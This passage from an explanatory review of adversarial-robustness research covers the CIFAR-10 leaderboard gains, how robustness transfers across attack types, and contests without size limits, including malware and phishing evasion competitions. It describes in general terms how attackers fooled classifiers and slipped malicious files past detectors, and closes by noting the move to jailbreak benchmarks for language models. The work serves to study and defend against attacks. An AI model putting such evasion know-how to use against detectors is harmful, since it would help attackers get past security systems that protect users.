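In practice the defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even if the model answers "cat" for all 1,000 copies, the defender can only be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which gives an R of about 1.23.

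The proof uses the length of δ at every step. A rule such as "any picture that still shows a cat" gives no length to put into the formula, so nobody could calculate how much the clouds overlap. Even changing the norm weakens the guarantee. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers all L-infinity changes only up to a size of just under 3/255, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by that much gives an L2 length of 0.64.

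A proof gives a minimum for a model's true robust accuracy, and an attack gives a maximum. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven minimum of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks because proofs often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with the proof in mind. The leaderboard lists no proven minimum for the top model, and a stronger attack could still lower its score of 73.71%.

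### From 44% to 74%

Scores from different years are comparable because the dataset and the limit have stayed the same. The table shows the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard at the end of each year, with each entry scored by the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against it.

| Year | Best robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
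| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra pictures |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Extra pictures |
| 2022 | 66.56% | Extra pictures |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues. Their own twenty-step attack reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Later, stronger attacks lowered that by less than two points, far less than most defences of that time lost.

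Several groups entered versions of a model that differ mainly in one respect, which helps to separate the causes of the rise. Two entries from a 2020 paper use the same large network, which reached 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them. Three entries from a 2021 paper all use 100 million synthetic images but networks of different sizes, and they reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. More data and a larger network thus each added about eight points.

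The best entry without added images, from 2024, reaches 58.09%. Better training methods and larger networks therefore added about 14 points to the 2018 result on the original data, and the last 16 points came only with added images. This split is rough because the leading entries also use better methods and larger networks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Using as much training computation as the earlier record of 70.69%, they reached 71.59% with a network less than a third as large. More computation raised the result to 73.71%.

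Defended models also lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. The top model on the leaderboard scores about one percentage point below the undefended network listed for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly. The best ordinary classifiers do better than that network, and Bunzel puts the highest published figure at 99.5%.

Progress on the leaderboard then stopped. The same model was still first in May 2026, and by Bunzel's count none of the 98 defended models is newer than 2024. The 76.6% that Habibi and colleagues reported in 2026 isn't directly comparable. The table doesn't show whether researchers ran out of ideas or computing power, or turned to other problems.

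### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues used their training runs to predict how far more computation could take this approach. In its simplest form, with perfect synthetic images, their formula for the loss is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. They fitted the other constants to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. From this they predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computation behind the current record, so the forecast extends the curve far beyond the data.

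To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if two of the four named the correct class, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look so much like another class that most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

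Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the graders were three of the researchers, and they saw only images from an attack on one model.

These results weaken the main practical argument for the norm bound, that the original labels stay correct. At 8/255, attacks on a very robust model make the original label wrong for at least 7% of the test images. The problem probably gets worse as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool a robust network also fooled people more easily, presumably because such a network misclassifies a picture only when it starts to look like something else.

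Most of the remaining gap between the model and people is real, however. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the invalid images, the model's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The model still misclassified 1,902 images that people could classify correctly.

### Measured for years and still unsolved

Critics can fairly point out that more than a decade of research has not solved even the simple problem of small changes to tiny images, which may have been meant as a first step towards security. The best model misclassifies about one in four attacked CIFAR-10 images, and on CIFAR-100 the leading entry gets only 42.66% right.

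Researchers could tell which defences failed only because the test was exact. The defence that won the 2017 contest scored 95.3%, and without a fixed limit on attacks, its inventors could have kept disputing which ones were fair. Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences, meaning those without a proof of robustness, have all been broken except those that used adversarial training. Distinguishing the one approach that worked from dozens that only seemed to is a real result, even though adversarial training takes a lot of compute and remains incomplete. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that if researchers can't make a classifier of tiny pictures robust with a reasonable amount of compute, doing so for much larger models may be impractical or even impossible.

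But each round of refutation has taught researchers less than the one before, as an exact test kept exposing the same mistake in new defences. Athalye and colleagues had to invent new techniques to break defences in 2018, while Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing ones in 2020. Zhang and colleagues also used existing techniques in 2024, and concluded that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods carefully.

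The argument for exact rules also supports rules that don't use Lp norms. A limit on how far an attacker may rotate a picture or shift its colours is just as precise, and Croce and colleagues mention spatial and colour changes among the alternatives already being studied. Critics could test claims under those rules in the same way, although a proof like the one for randomised smoothing would need new mathematics for each. The field would have lost the comparison with earlier results by switching, and that loss grows with every model tested at 8/255.

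## Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to other attacks?

Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped that solving the toy problem of small perturbations would also help with other problems. By 2018 researchers could test this on the MNIST network from Mądry's group, because nobody had broken it within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. Other researchers had already fooled it with small changes measured in other norms. Gilmer and colleagues allowed changes of any size, as long as the picture still clearly showed the original digit.

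One of their attacks changed only the background. It preserved every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of one, and changed the rest freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle, repeating this until the network gave a wrong answer. It used no information about the network's weights, architecture or training data, and needed a median of six tries.

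The background changes are large in every Lp norm. A limit large enough to allow them would also allow changes that turn one digit into another. Gilmer and colleagues therefore thought better defences under the standard rules were unlikely to stop this attack. They concluded that the best solutions to the toy problem essentially optimised its metric and didn't seem to generalise.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found out how such a network resists small changes. They trained one with the same design and the same limit, and saw that its first layer had learned filters of the form

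max(0, α · (x − ε)),

where x is a pixel value and α a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are 0. An L-infinity attacker can raise them only to 0.3, and the filter sets anything up to 0.3 back to 0. So the network had learned to ignore faint marks, which is no help against an attacker who can make bright ones. This probably explains the background attack as well. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose between L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, accuracy was 0.2%.

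The filter also hides gradients, because raising a pixel from 0 to 0.1 doesn't change the filter's output. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had hidden gradients too. L1 and L2 limits allow large changes to single pixels (L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Under these limits, the network did well against gradient attacks but failed against attacks that use no gradients.

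### Training against several attacks at once

If robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to others, a defender can train on several. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image and trained the network on the altered version with the highest loss. For CIFAR-10, they used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. They tested on 1,000 images and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both kinds of attack.

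| CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity or L1 | L-infinity or rotation and shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible, judging by the specialised networks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 71.0% against them. Its published averages imply about 9% accuracy against rotations and shifts alone, compared with 5.9% for the undefended network, so almost none of its robustness carried over. Robustness from L1 training carried over much better to L-infinity attacks, with 53.4% accuracy.

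Training on both kinds of perturbation came within about five points of the best possible result, but it required running two attacks on every image. On MNIST, however, training against all three norms gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because training again hid the network's gradients.

Attackers can also combine two kinds of perturbation. When Tramèr and Boneh used part of the permitted perturbation to rotate and shift CIFAR-10 images and the rest to add L-infinity noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining L-infinity and L1 noise had less effect, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They had proved that combining these two types of noise gives attackers no advantage against a linear classifier, and neural networks are close to linear near the data.

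They also proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable, at least in a simple artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each of d other, weak features averages η times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the weak features of an example labeled +1 add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum is right about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can lower the average sum by 400, to −200, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can barely change the sum. The L-infinity attacker therefore defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features, and the L1 attacker defeats one that relies on the strong feature. Averaged over these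 two attackers, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity noise and rotations, where the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it. They caution that real data are far more complicated, and their own CIFAR-10 networks did much better than guessing. The proof still shows how a defence can make a network more vulnerable to other attacks, by training it to rely on features that a different attacker can manipulate.

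### Attacks the defender has not seen

Training on every attack only works if the defender knows them all in advance. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested keeping some kinds of change out of training and using them only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 48 adversarially trained networks this way in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Besides the usual norm-bounded attacks, they used attacks that warped the image, altered its compressed JPEG form, or added fog, snow or patterned noise. The attacker tuned each effect to fool the network.

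They scored a network against one attack as follows:

score = 100 × (its accuracy, summed over six attack strengths) / (the best accuracy from training on that same attack, summed over the same strengths)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its designers had known the attack. The last column of the table averages this score over six attacks that were not used in training.

| L-infinity limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against unseen attacks |
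| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Goodfellow's hope was partly justified, since training against small perturbations tripled the score against attacks not used in training. But when the training limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the L-infinity score kept rising while the score against those other attacks fell. A contest that measured only L-infinity robustness would have ranked the network trained at 16/255 above the one trained at 4/255, even though it did worse on average against the other attacks. The usual ImageNet limit is 4/255, which on this evidence is about where training helps most against other attacks.

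L2 training carried over better and scored 50.7. Training on L2 and L-infinity together took twice the computation and scored 50.9. Networks trained on a particular attack scored above 80 against it, so even the best general result was far below what a defender could achieve by knowing the attack in advance.

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version of the study under the same title, with 18 new attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In each attack, the attacker uses the projected gradient method to tune a set of values, such as the brightness of every snowflake. The rules limit the norm of these values rather than the norm of the change to the pixels, so the test is as exact as the usual one even though the changes to the picture are plainly visible. The researchers also checked with human participants that people could still recognise what the pictures showed.

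The table gives accuracy against the eight main attacks. The first three columns of figures are for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, after normal training, adversarial training with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and adversarial training with L2 changes of up to 5. The last column is for ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer, larger network trained on more images but without adversarial training.

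| Attack | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 | ConvNeXt-V2, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG (alters the compressed form) | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Elastic (warps the picture) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% |
| Wood (overlays rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% |
| Glitch (shifts colours in bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Kaleidoscope (overlays polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
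| Pixel (makes the picture blocky) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
| Gabor (overlays patterned noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% |

The three ResNets have the same architecture, so their differences come from training. Adversarial training raised the average from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to about 55%. The averages look much worse than the 2019 scores mainly because they are plain accuracies, while the 2019 scores were divided by what a specialised network could achieve.

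ConvNeXt-V2 had the highest average of the four even though it got every image wrong under an ordinary L-infinity attack at 4/255. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need Lp robustness to do comparatively well against unforeseen attacks, though ConvNeXt-V2 still misclassified four out of five images in their test. Croce and colleagues' "necessary but not sufficient" claim still holds for an attacker who can also make small numerical changes, since those fool ConvNeXt-V2 every time.

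The results count more against using norm-bounded scores to rank models. The L-infinity ResNet beat the L2 ResNet under the L-infinity attack, 38.9% to 34.1%, but did worse on the other attacks. The ranking also reversed for two newer networks, both trained at 4/255. One scored 58.0% against L-infinity and 22.3% against the eight attacks, while the other scored 57.1% and 25.8%. Only a few points separate each pair, so large gains on a leaderboard may still carry over, but the results suggest that a lead of one or two points is a poor guide to performance against other attacks.

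*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes most defences as closely tied to the one predefined threat used in training, and much weaker outside it. Changes to the training objective, including two well-known variants of adversarial training, had improved robustness only marginally across different perturbation limits. A defender can train a separate model for each limit, but the amount of training then grows with the number of limits.

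*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which design choices make models more robust to types of perturbation not used in their training. It covers 23 types on six datasets. All of its attacks use the standard L1, L2 or L-infinity norms, and the other perturbations are ordinary image corruptions with no attacker. The study therefore does not test whether robustness carries over to attacks outside these norms.

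### Corruptions, drawings and new tasks

Robust networks might still be useful where there is no attacker. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did better than normally trained versions of the same networks on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings. They also relied more on shape. For example, given a test image that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, they were more likely to answer "cat", as a person would.

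The result for unfamiliar styles may overstate the gain from robustness, because Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on these pictures by accuracy on clean ones. Suppose a normal network gets 80% of clean photographs and 40% of sketches right, and a robust network gets 70% and 38%. The robust network has the better ratio, 0.54 against 0.50, but recognises fewer sketches. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so part of the reported gain could come from that drop.

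Hesse and colleagues do not list robustness to common corruptions, such as compression and changes in contrast, among the benefits of adversarial training. Training on more images made networks more robust to corruptions, but it made transformers, one family of networks, less robust to small adversarial changes.

Methods developed for corruptions can also help against attackers. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple edits, without adversarial examples. It raised a normal ResNet-50's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Adversarial training raised the score more, but its better settings lowered clean accuracy by several points.

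Adversarial training also has unwelcome side effects. Hesse and colleagues found that it made accuracy more uneven across classes and tended to make a network's confidence estimates less reliable. Croce and colleagues found that robust models are significantly underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence estimates. An earlier study found that adversarial training improved ResNets' confidence estimates, so its effect on them may depend on the network.

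Croce and colleagues also list uses of robust models outside security. One is transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained for one task to another. Grosse and colleagues' survey showed that this is common, so better starting features could be widely useful. Robust models can also be easier to interpret, and robustness can stabilise the training of networks that generate images. These are good reasons to study adversarial training, but they would hold even if no attacker kept to the norm limit, so they aren't evidence that the limit describes attackers realistically.

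### When a network ignores too much

A network can also fail by keeping its old label when an attacker changes what the picture shows. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call these inputs "invariance-based" adversarial examples. They found such examples inside the Lp limit, and networks trained to be robust within a norm were more vulnerable to them than undefended networks.

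The cause is that norms don't match human perception. Suppose a few short strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by changing 12 pixels from black to white. This change has an L2 size of √12, or about 3.5. Sliding the original 3 sideways by one pixel might change 50 pixels by the full range, for an L2 size of about 7.1. A network that keeps the same label under every L2 change of up to 7.1 will classify the shifted 3 correctly, but it will also label the 8 as a 3. Any L2 limit low enough to avoid this mistake, such as 3, is too low to guarantee the correct label for the shifted image.

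In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues changed the true class of images while staying within limits for which the best classifiers were provably robust. Because a provably robust classifier gives the same answer after any permitted change, it gets these altered images wrong. Smaller limits didn't entirely solve the problem, since even training within conservative limits made networks too insensitive. They suggested that pursuing Lp robustness "may be inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples.

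This affects how leaderboards should count errors. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, some attacked images no longer clearly showed their original class, and these all counted as errors because the model had changed its answer. A model that kept the original label would have scored higher, even on images that people would now put in a different class. Near the top of the ranking, a defender can therefore gain points by making a model less sensitive than a person to changes in an image.

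### What seems to decide whether robustness transfers

Similarity between attacks is only a rough guide to whether robustness carries over. In Kang and colleagues' study, L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the score against L2 attacks from 17.2 to 73.6, far more than it raised the average for the other attacks. The JPEG attack also makes many small numerical changes, though to the compressed picture, and L2 training helped against it more than against any other attack in the 2023 study. Overlaid polygons and patterned noise are very different from small pixel changes, and adversarial training did almost nothing against them. But snow also covers parts of a picture with visible marks, and adversarial training raised accuracy against it from 0.1% to over 15%. None of these studies gives a rule that would have predicted this difference.

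The perturbation limit used in training affects robustness even to closely related attacks. The score against L2 attacks fell from 73.6 to 41.9 as the L-infinity limit rose from 4/255 to 32/255. Robustness from L2 training carried over better. The L2-trained network with the best score against unseen attacks also scored 79.6 against L-infinity attacks, close to the 82.6 from L-infinity training at 8/255.

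One possible reason is that an L2 attacker can either spread a change over the whole picture or concentrate it. The limit for that network, 2400 on the 0–255 scale, would let an attacker change about 88 colour values by the full range, whereas an L-infinity attacker at 8/255 can't change any value by more than about 3% of that range. Training under the L2 limit may therefore expose a network to a wider variety of changes. The network also has less chance to learn a shortcut like the one on MNIST, where ignoring faint marks was enough to pass the L-infinity test.

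## What happened when contests dropped the size limit?

From 2018 on, a few contests let attackers do more than make small changes to pixel values. Each needed another rule in place of epsilon to stop attackers from swapping one picture for another.

### Birds and bicycles

Google Brain announced the least restricted of these contests in September 2018. Models had to tell birds from bicycles. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) invited attackers to submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including their own photographs, 3D renderings or the output of a generative model. The organisers included Goodfellow, who had introduced the fixed L-infinity limit in 2014, and Carlini, who later defended it.

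*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the full rules. A defending model could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It could abstain on every attacked image, but on no more than 20% of a private set of clean images, and it had to label the remaining clean images correctly. Attackers would get the model's code and weights, and a single confident error on a valid image would defeat the defense.

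The organisers had replaced the limit on how much an image could be changed with a limit on what it could show. At least three people would look at each submitted image, and it counted only if all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects, a bird or a bicycle, and not the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, lie wholly inside it and have nothing in front of it, and drawings and toys were not allowed. A bird half hidden behind a branch was therefore invalid, though a real attacker might well use such an image.

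The organisers reserved half the prize money for the first defence to survive 90 days with a bounty on it, and the other half for attackers. Because people had to check every image, a team could submit only ten attacks a day, and the organisers planned to collect and judge them weekly.

The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks to test whether the task was possible at all. Two were ordinary small-perturbation attacks, one in L-infinity and one in L2, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The table gives accuracy at 80% coverage, which lets a model abstain on a fifth of the images.

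| Model | Submitted | Rotation and shift | L-infinity | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR adversarial training | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up didn't mean much. Brown and colleagues themselves built a sham defence that added random noise to the image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, and it completely stopped both small-perturbation attacks.

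According to the project's GitHub page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers were checking the last of these entries and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of that notice in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, is dated April 2020. The code last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, shows nothing newer. The prize phase seems never to have opened, so nobody won the 90-day prize.

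Some research still followed. Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li built TRADESv2 on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, also used the bird-or-bicycle data, but only in one appendix experiment. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) was closer to the contest's aim. It used an image generator to produce new handwritten digits that fooled a classifier proven robust to small perturbations. In November 2019, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* still described the area as "relatively under-explored".

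### ImageNet without epsilon

In 2021 researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other institutions ran an ImageNet contest linked to the computer vision conference CVPR. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) justified the contest with the critics' argument that large, visible changes are the greater threat in practice.

As in 2017, entrants attacked networks they couldn't inspect. In the first two rounds a program scored the altered images:

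score = 100 · A · F · P

A is the share of images that fooled the networks. F measures how natural the altered images look as a set, by comparing their statistics with those of the originals. P depends on a distance d between each altered image and its original, which a neural network computes from its inner layers:

P = √(1 − 2(d − 0.2)), with d clipped to lie between 0.2 and 0.7.

If d reaches 0.7, P is zero and so is the whole score. The organisers added this term to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which would have fooled the networks easily. Entrants also lost points for straying from the original, even though no rule forbade it.

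Twenty teams could reach the final, where the organisers ran the teams' programs on 5,000 new images and people took over the scoring. Five annotators compared each successful image with its original. If the majority decided that it no longer showed the same thing, it scored nothing. The annotators also graded each image's quality on five levels, the highest being "basically consistent with the original", and an image could earn at most one point.

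| Place | What kept the change in check | Final score (out of 5,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The smallest L-infinity limit that seemed to work, from 4/255 to 64/255 | 2,210 |
| 2 | No pixel limit; changes concentrated in fine detail | 2,114 |
| 3 | Penalties for visible difference, with very small steps | 1,861 |
| 4 | L-infinity limit of 32/255 | 1,816 |
| 5 | L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 1,805 |

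Three of the top five teams imposed an L-infinity limit on themselves. The third-placed team set no limit, but its attack took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072 on the 0–255 scale, which add up to at most 16.6, barely above the highest limit of 2017. These four teams also used random resizing, a 2017 defence that Xie and colleagues had turned into an attack, and three of them used the momentum method of the 2017 winners. The fourth-placed team dropped momentum because it made the changes easier to see.

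Only the runner-up took a different approach, using a Fourier transform to put most of its changes into fine detail, where the eye is less sensitive. It had the lowest success rate of the five in both early rounds, yet finished less than 5% behind the winner.

The fourth-placed team's account suggests that the scoring, rather than attachment to the old contests, explains the pattern in the table. The team tried many methods in the first round and settled on L-infinity changes because they got a higher machine score. The human grading also favored small changes. The team fooled the final's target model on 95.5% of images, but its points imply an average grade of only 1.9 out of 5, counting images with a changed meaning as zero. The winner averaged 2.85 with a success rate of about 78%. If judges reward resemblance to the original image, it makes sense to look for the smallest change that works,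 whatever one's training.

The winners developed their attack further in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). The words "Minimum Changes" in the title show how little the goal had changed. The winners put the number of teams at 1,559, while Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from "around one hundred teams". The 1,559 figure probably includes every team that registered.

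### Files that must still run

Security companies had meanwhile adopted a rule based on what a file did rather than how closely it resembled the original. In the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, in 2019, entrants altered fifty malicious files to get them past three detectors. Each altered file had to keep its original functionality, according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. The organisers checked this by running each file in a sandbox, a sealed-off system that records what a program does.

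The 2019 contest gave attackers full access to the detectors. For 2020, the organisers hid two of the three detectors, added a defence track, and broke ties in favour of whoever had sent the fewest queries. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, about 60 people registered, two submitted a valid defence, and five got a working malicious file past at least one detector.

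The functionality check went wrong that year. While fixing a small fault, the organisers introduced a bug that passed every file as valid for the last five days, including files that crashed. They noticed only after they had chosen a winner and read his solution, and they had to give first place to another team. The 2019 contest had problems with its testing environment too. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reported a score of 133 out of 150 for the company's entrant but warned that these problems might still change it.

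A phishing track followed in 2021. In Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021), co-founder Zoltan Balazs said the organisers chose it to "lower barriers to entry" for people without much experience of malware. Entrants received ten fake phishing pages and could rewrite the source code in any way, as long as each page looked the same in a browser. A program checked this by comparing screenshots, which took little effort but was so strict that one contestant had to abandon his first approach because the page came out very slightly different.

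CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* explains that a good trick tends to work on every page or on none, which would make a poor contest. The organisers therefore built seven versions of their detector, each harder to fool than the last, for a maximum of 70 points. Four of the nine participants still scored 70, so the number of queries decided their ranking: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

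Winners in both tracks generally disguised the malicious content from the detector and surrounded it with harmless, ordinary-looking material. The result could differ from the original almost everywhere. The team from the security company Kaspersky, which won the phishing track, wanted to beat a rival who had needed only 343 queries. That ruled out the standard attack methods, so the team relied on its understanding of web pages.

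According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*, the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 malware submissions in 2021, but the top contestants still got between 25 and 32 files past every detector. Most of the submissions were presumably failed attempts by people who kept trying. A detector that lets through one working file in 500 attempts gives a company little protection against attackers who can retry freely.

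The winners of the 2020 defence track, Erwin Quiring and four colleagues from the Technical University of Braunschweig, also described their system in a paper, *Against All Odds* (2020). The system combined several kinds of classifier with a stateful defence, which takes earlier queries into account. Most norm-bounded tests can't evaluate such a defence because they present each image on its own.

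In 2022 the contest dropped malware and, as Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* reports, added face recognition. Adversa AI announced that an altered face would earn points only if it looked identical to the original, so the old requirement returned with the images.

### What it costs to judge validity

In the 2021 ImageNet final, five people answered two questions about every image that fooled the model. If all twenty finalists had fooled it on all 5,000 images, this would have required a million answers.

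In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks had tested their images on people, and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results. They propose using 690 annotators for each pair of attack and model. Each annotator passes a colour-blindness test, then rates 50 altered images, 50 untouched ones and six attention checks. At 13 minutes per annotator and £7.60 an hour, wages would come to about £1,140 for each pair.

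A single research group can afford that, but testing many models, as a leaderboard does, is expensive. Running one attack against each of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted would cost about £111,000, and every improvement to the attack would mean paying again. Fazlija and colleagues hoped their first studies would show that far fewer annotators are enough.

When the group applied the method, people could easily tell altered images from authentic ones, though earlier papers had called such changes imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025) bases this finding on more than 30,000 ratings. It is a serious problem for those papers, but less of a problem for a spammer, who doesn't care whether the picture looks edited. Brown and Olsson used "unrestricted" to mean any picture of a bird. In much of the later work, it means a change with no Lp limit that people should still fail to notice. Gilmer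 and colleagues couldn't find a real case with that requirement.

Delay matters as well as money. An attacker working under a norm limit can try thousands of variations overnight and know immediately which are valid. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, attackers could have run the model themselves just as often, but they would have waited days to learn whether the judges accepted an image. Functional checks are much faster, but the five lost days of 2020 showed that the organisers have to get a complicated system right. Norm-bounded tests have bugs too, as Zhang and colleagues found, but anyone can check the size of the changes.

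None of these contests produced a series of comparable results like the one for CIFAR-10, which rose from 44% to 74%. The malware organisers changed the detectors and rules from year to year, and nobody can send a new attack to the 2021 annotators and expect them to apply the same standard.

### Clean rules or old habits?

One explanation for low participation in some contests is that a field can't make progress without clear rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that norms, as a proxy for visual similarity, let researchers compare methods numerically. The other explanation is that by 2018 researchers already had code, baselines and habits suited to the norm-bounded problem.

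The bird-or-bicycle contest provides almost no evidence for the first view, although it looks like the best example. Its front page lists only two outside entries on the main task, and both were for the warm-up, which had fixed attacks, automatic scoring and mostly the usual small perturbations. The rules without a size limit never came into force, so the lack of entries doesn't show that researchers avoided them. The episode does suggest that human judging is hard to get started, since two years after the announcement the organisers still hadn't opened the phase that needed it.

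The 2021 ImageNet contest drew about a hundred active teams, roughly as many as the 91 untargeted attacks in the 2017 final. Dropping the size limit evidently didn't deter entrants when a program scored their work quickly and people judged it only at the end. This is evidence against the strong claim that a contest needs a norm. It shows little more than that, because the quick score also measured how closely the altered images resembled the originals.

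The malware and phishing contests are the closest thing to a control group for testing whether habit explains low turnout. In a survey after the 2021 edition, half of the respondents had a background in information security and 38% in machine learning, and the winners did not limit themselves to small changes. Turnout was still modest. More than 120 people registered that year, but only nine entered the phishing track, even though it had automatic checks and needed no knowledge of malware. Unfamiliarity with rules that set no size limit can't explain this, since security professionals work under such rules every day.

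The comparison is flawed because the incentives changed along with the people. ImageNet entrants lost points if their images didn't resemble the originals, while malware authors gained nothing from resemblance. Separating habit from incentive would require researchers trained on norm-bounded attacks to enter an image contest that offered prizes but no reward for staying close to an original. The prize phase planned in 2018 would have been such a contest.

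## What did the move to language models show?

Around 2023, many researchers who had worked on image classifiers turned to large language models. For example, five of the eight people who wrote the RobustBench paper also worked on JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on language models. They knew norm-bounded methods well, but the usual rules for attacks on text set no limit on what an attacker may write.

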